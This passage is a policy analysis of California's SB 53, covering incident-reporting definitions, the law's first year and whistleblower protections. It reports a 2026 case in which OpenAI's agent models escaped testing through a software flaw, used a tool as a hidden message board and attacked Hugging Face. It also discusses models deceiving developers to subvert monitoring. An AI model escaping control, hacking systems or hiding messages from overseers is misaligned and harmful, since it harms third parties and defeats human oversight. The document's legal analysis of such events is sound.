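Legislators did more to follow the group's advice that thresholds should change with the technology. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of the companies and models covered. It has to consider whether developers can know in advance that the law will apply to them, how complex the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. These three considerations match the working group's practical criteria for a threshold and are among the clearest signs of the report's influence on the law's operative text. An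 earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Now the department can only advise, and the legislature has to pass a new law to change the definition.

### Would an AI agent's escape count as an incident?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. According to KQED, the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, and they took more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a software tool that they had also turned into an improvised message board. Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

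Such an escape is reportable only if it fits one of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53. The first is unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. This can include an autonomous cyberattack by a model that has evaded its developer, but the damage would have to reach 50 casualties or $1 billion. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but no one is known to have been injured.

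The fourth category applies, even if no harm results, when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Breaking through a technical barrier is not necessarily deception, though hiding messages from the developer might be. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but that exception may not cover an escape from a test of something else, such as hacking skill. Wiener's office gave the example of a model that lies about its safeguards during routine testing, which suggests that an incident is not exempt just because it happens during a test.

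The state concluded that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold for reporting, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". LawAI considered it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered mandatory disclosure. The state's conclusion is well supported for the three categories that require harm. The fourth depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI, and the escape alone does not establish whether they did.

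The working group shares some responsibility for this gap because it recommended starting with a narrow definition based on specific harms. But it also wanted officials to review the reports and revise the criteria, and it suggested letting agencies widen them. SB 53 adopted a narrow definition without giving agencies that power, and the Department of Technology's annual review does not cover the definition of an incident. Late amendments narrowed some categories further by requiring actual harm.

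Nobody outside the state government and the companies can tell how many incidents developers have reported. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce anonymized summaries until 2027. The public learned about the Hugging Face attack from the two companies and from investigators to whom OpenAI gave limited access. According to Mission Local, those investigators agreed not to examine whether OpenAI acted appropriately on what it knew.

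### The law's first year

When SB 53 took effect in January 2026, several leading developers had already published safety frameworks, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic had supported the bill partly because it would formalize existing practice. The main change for large developers was that they could now face financial penalties for breaking their own published commitments.

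In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI's chief executive described as the first to reach the company's "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". In September the Midas Project, which had supported the bill, alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Neither allegation is known to have led to a penalty. Both show that a published framework gives outsiders something specific to check, which is how the working group expected public disclosure to help.

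Attorney General Rob Bonta began investigating OpenAI in September after the Hugging Face attack and then served it with a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued the company on 16 November. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) and Holtzclaw's *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) both described the lawsuit's central claim as a lack of adequate safeguards. SB 53 sets no general standard for safeguards, but it requires a large developer to apply those in its framework. It also leaves companies' other legal duties in place, so a lawsuit over the attack is not necessarily an attempt to enforce SB 53.

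By then the law had critics on several sides. Wiener told Mission Local that Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047. The attack supports his view that SB 53 is too narrow, but it does not show that SB 1047 would have prevented the escape. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

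*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) called the law a critical first step and argued that California needs stronger outside evaluation and enough information about serious incidents. It also pointed out that much depends on decisions the state has yet to make, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The paper's thirteen authors include Cuéllar and Scott Singer, who led the project, but not Bommasani.

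SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi and her co-authors. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of SB 53's 15 days. But LawAI found that all three states define a critical safety incident the same way, so the shorter deadline would not have made it any clearer whether the Hugging Face attack had to be reported.

Federal law could still displace these requirements, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In the summer of 2025, before SB 53 passed, the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI. In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). SB 53 also allows the Office of Emergency Services to let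 developers comply with a federal incident-reporting standard instead of California's if the federal one is at least as strict.

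## Whistleblower protection in the report and in the law

The working group counted whistleblowing as a form of transparency because a developer's own staff are often the only people who can tell that its public account is wrong. Most of what outsiders know about a developer's practices is what the developer chose to release, and employees can disclose what it left out. Bommasani and colleagues cited "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 open letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies joined outside researchers in arguing for this kind of disclosure.

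### The questions the working group asked

A whistleblower law forbids employers from retaliating against people who report wrongdoing. The working group used the federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 to identify the issues any such law must address, but it did not draft a law and left most of the answers to legislators.

Most existing whistleblower laws for private companies protect all employees. A central question for AI, in the group's view, was whether to protect contractors and other outsiders too. Wider coverage could make companies more accountable, but it might also require them to set up more reporting channels and legal arrangements. The group added this discussion of non-employees to the final version after respondents to the March draft asked for more on whistleblowers. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*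 said the group recommended protecting contractors, but the report only sets out the trade-off.

Many existing laws protect only reports of illegal conduct. The group's most important suggestion was that policymakers consider protecting a broader range of reports. Suppose a company releases a model without following the protocol in its own safety policy. The release may be dangerous without breaking any law, and an employee fired for reporting it could have no legal remedy. The group pointed to cybersecurity, where people already report risks under a "good faith" standard.

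A law also has to specify who may receive a whistleblower's report, such as the company's board or a designated government office. The group wanted this procedure to be clear, both to protect whistleblowers and to keep trade secrets and dangerous information from people who should not have them. It added that existing protections are generally stronger for public employees, although private companies build most foundation models.

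In a footnote, the group says it deliberately left out enforcement and non-disclosure agreements, though it calls both essential. These are large omissions. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate hearing in September 2024 that employees stood to lose all their equity in the company unless they signed an agreement not to criticize it.

### How SB 53 answers them

As passed, SB 53 gives its main protections to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the term could cover anyone who works on information security or only a small team that handles catastrophic risk, and a court may have to decide. The wording favors a broad reading. For whistleblowers, the law counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if it causes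 only property damage. This definition is broader than the one for companies' own incident reports.

A covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules.

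The law requires a reasonable belief, not proof, so an employee can be protected even if they turn out to be wrong and nobody has been hurt. San Francisco Public Press reported that protection mostly begins after death or injury, but that confuses two parts of the law. The incident definitions, most of which do require harm, help determine whose job is covered and do not limit what that person can report. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the same outlet that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. Even without a requirement of proof, the judgment is difficult, because an employee has to decide whether a single incident could reach the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. LawAI expects this to discourage reports, and contrasts it with New York's general whistleblower law, which covers significant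 harm to even one person.

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. Officers and directors see the reports and responses at least quarterly, except any officer or director accused in the report. Employees need only good faith to use this channel, a lower standard than reasonable cause. LawAI warns that an employee who meets only the lower standard has no retaliation claim under SB 53 if the company identifies them, and that the law does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to do so.

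SB 53 goes further than the report on the two subjects the group set aside. It bans contracts and company policies that prevent a covered employee from making a protected report, so a non-disclosure agreement cannot block a report to the attorney general, but it can still restrict what the employee tells the public. In a lawsuit, an employee must show that a protected report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by the demanding standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons. Courts can temporarily block the retaliation and award attorney's fees. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, and LawAI thinks a whistleblower's own lawsuit is more likely to deter a large company.

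From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of covered employees' reports, with identifying details removed. The reports themselves are exempt from the public records law.

### When a company's own rules become law

SB 53 partly closes the gap the working group identified, mainly by requiring large frontier developers to comply with their own published frameworks. Releasing a model in breach of that framework is now illegal, so an employee who reports the breach is reporting a violation of the law.

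Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, protects employees in every industry who report suspected violations to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for people who are not covered employees. A software engineer with no safety duties can therefore report a broken safety commitment under section 1102.5, even though breaking that commitment might not have violated any law before SB 53.

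The gap remains for smaller frontier developers, which are not required to have a framework. In late January 2026, LawAI listed OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer. A framework also only has to cover catastrophic risk, and because each company writes its own, it can commit to little and leave its employees with few violations to report.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that existing whistleblower law was sufficient. In a joint letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they objected to rewriting that law "for just one industry" and cited protections such as the Labor Code's for employees who report unsafe working conditions. They said tying protection to illegal acts gave everyone a clear standard, while researchers doing experimental work might reasonably disagree about what was dangerous.

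They were right that illegality is easier to judge than danger. But section 1102.5 did not cover the working group's example, in which the company had broken no law. Now that frameworks are binding, the general law covers many such cases, and SB 53's separate protection matters most when a danger involves no broken rule. San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws on aviation, cars and railroads, and California's health care law, already protect people who report hazards that are not illegal. This undercuts Senator Wiener's description of the provision as "a very bold new step", but it also suggests that other industries have been able to operate under such a standard.

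### Provisions older than the report

The report cannot be the original source of these protections, because they were proposed before it appeared. SB 1047 would already have let employees report violations to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) reproduces the new bill as it stood on 5 March 2025, thirteen days before the working group published its draft. That version already protected reports of serious danger even if no law had been broken, and it included the anonymous channel, the monthly updates and the same burden of proof. The whistleblower chapter was unchanged in the version of 27 March, reproduced in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB53* (2025), so the draft report had no immediate effect on it.

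The Assembly committee later wrote that the bill "takes these recommendations into account", which can only be true of later changes to the bill. The most important change let covered employees report violations of the transparency rules, which were added in July and drew on the report. The report therefore helped whistleblowers mostly by contributing to rules whose violation they could report.

Other changes narrowed the protections. The March bill covered all of a developer's employees, its corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisors who worked on risk. Amendments in early September removed the contractors and limited the new protections to employees in safety roles. The committee pointed out that this left out auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. One late change broadened the protections by lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries that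 defines the gravest risks, from more than 100 in March to more than 50 in the final law.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the narrower scope. He told San Francisco Public Press that if too many people qualified, more of them might use the protections unfairly, and that AI companies had legitimate concerns about trade secrets. Wiener told the outlet that he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his office declined to say who had been involved. The group had made no recommendation on covering contractors, but removing them gave up the accountability benefits the group had described.

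LawAI's broadest criticism is that SB 53 relies on individual employees to disclose catastrophic risks when it could have required companies to do so. A company that discovers a specific and substantial danger does not have to report it to the state unless it amounts to a critical safety incident. Large developers do send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, which takes some of the burden off employees, but the companies write those summaries themselves. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, told the 2024 Senate hearing that a would-be whistleblower is "alone against a company making a ton of money". The state may not act even on a well-founded warning, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken.

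### Four cases

Suppose a safety engineer at a large frontier developer learns that the company skipped a test its framework requires, and tells the attorney general. Both SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect her, which is the strongest protection available. She does not need to show that skipping the test was dangerous, and she is protected even if she is mistaken, as long as her belief was reasonable.

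A contractor who tests the same model and discovers the same breach has neither protection. LawAI suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that he is an employee. The contractor, like anyone else, can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but SB 53 would not stop the company from ending his contract for doing so. The March bill might not have helped him either, because it defined a contractor as a firm and some of its managers, which left unclear whether it covered individual freelancers.

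Section 1102.5 protects an engineer who works on, say, the company's billing software if she tells a government agency or her manager that the company has broken its framework. If she believes a model is dangerous but knows of no violation, she is probably unprotected, because SB 53 protects that kind of report only when a covered employee makes it.

An employee who goes to a journalist takes the greatest risk, even if he works in safety and everything he says is true. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. Private organizations that evaluate AI models aren't on the law's list of permitted recipients either. An employee's job may include talking to evaluators, but the company's permission isn't legal protection, and he and the company may later disagree about what it allowed.

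### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute of this kind became public on 9 October 2026, when OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), published by the Associated Press, reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not give a more specific reason.

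The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

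The three were safety researchers, so they may well have been covered employees if California law governed their employment. But METR is a private organization, so SB 53 would not protect a disclosure to it as it would one to the attorney general. The law could still apply if one of them had also raised a qualifying concern with a manager or a government authority, and if that had contributed to the dismissal. Neither account settles those questions or establishes that OpenAI violated the law, and Chan's report does not mention SB 53.
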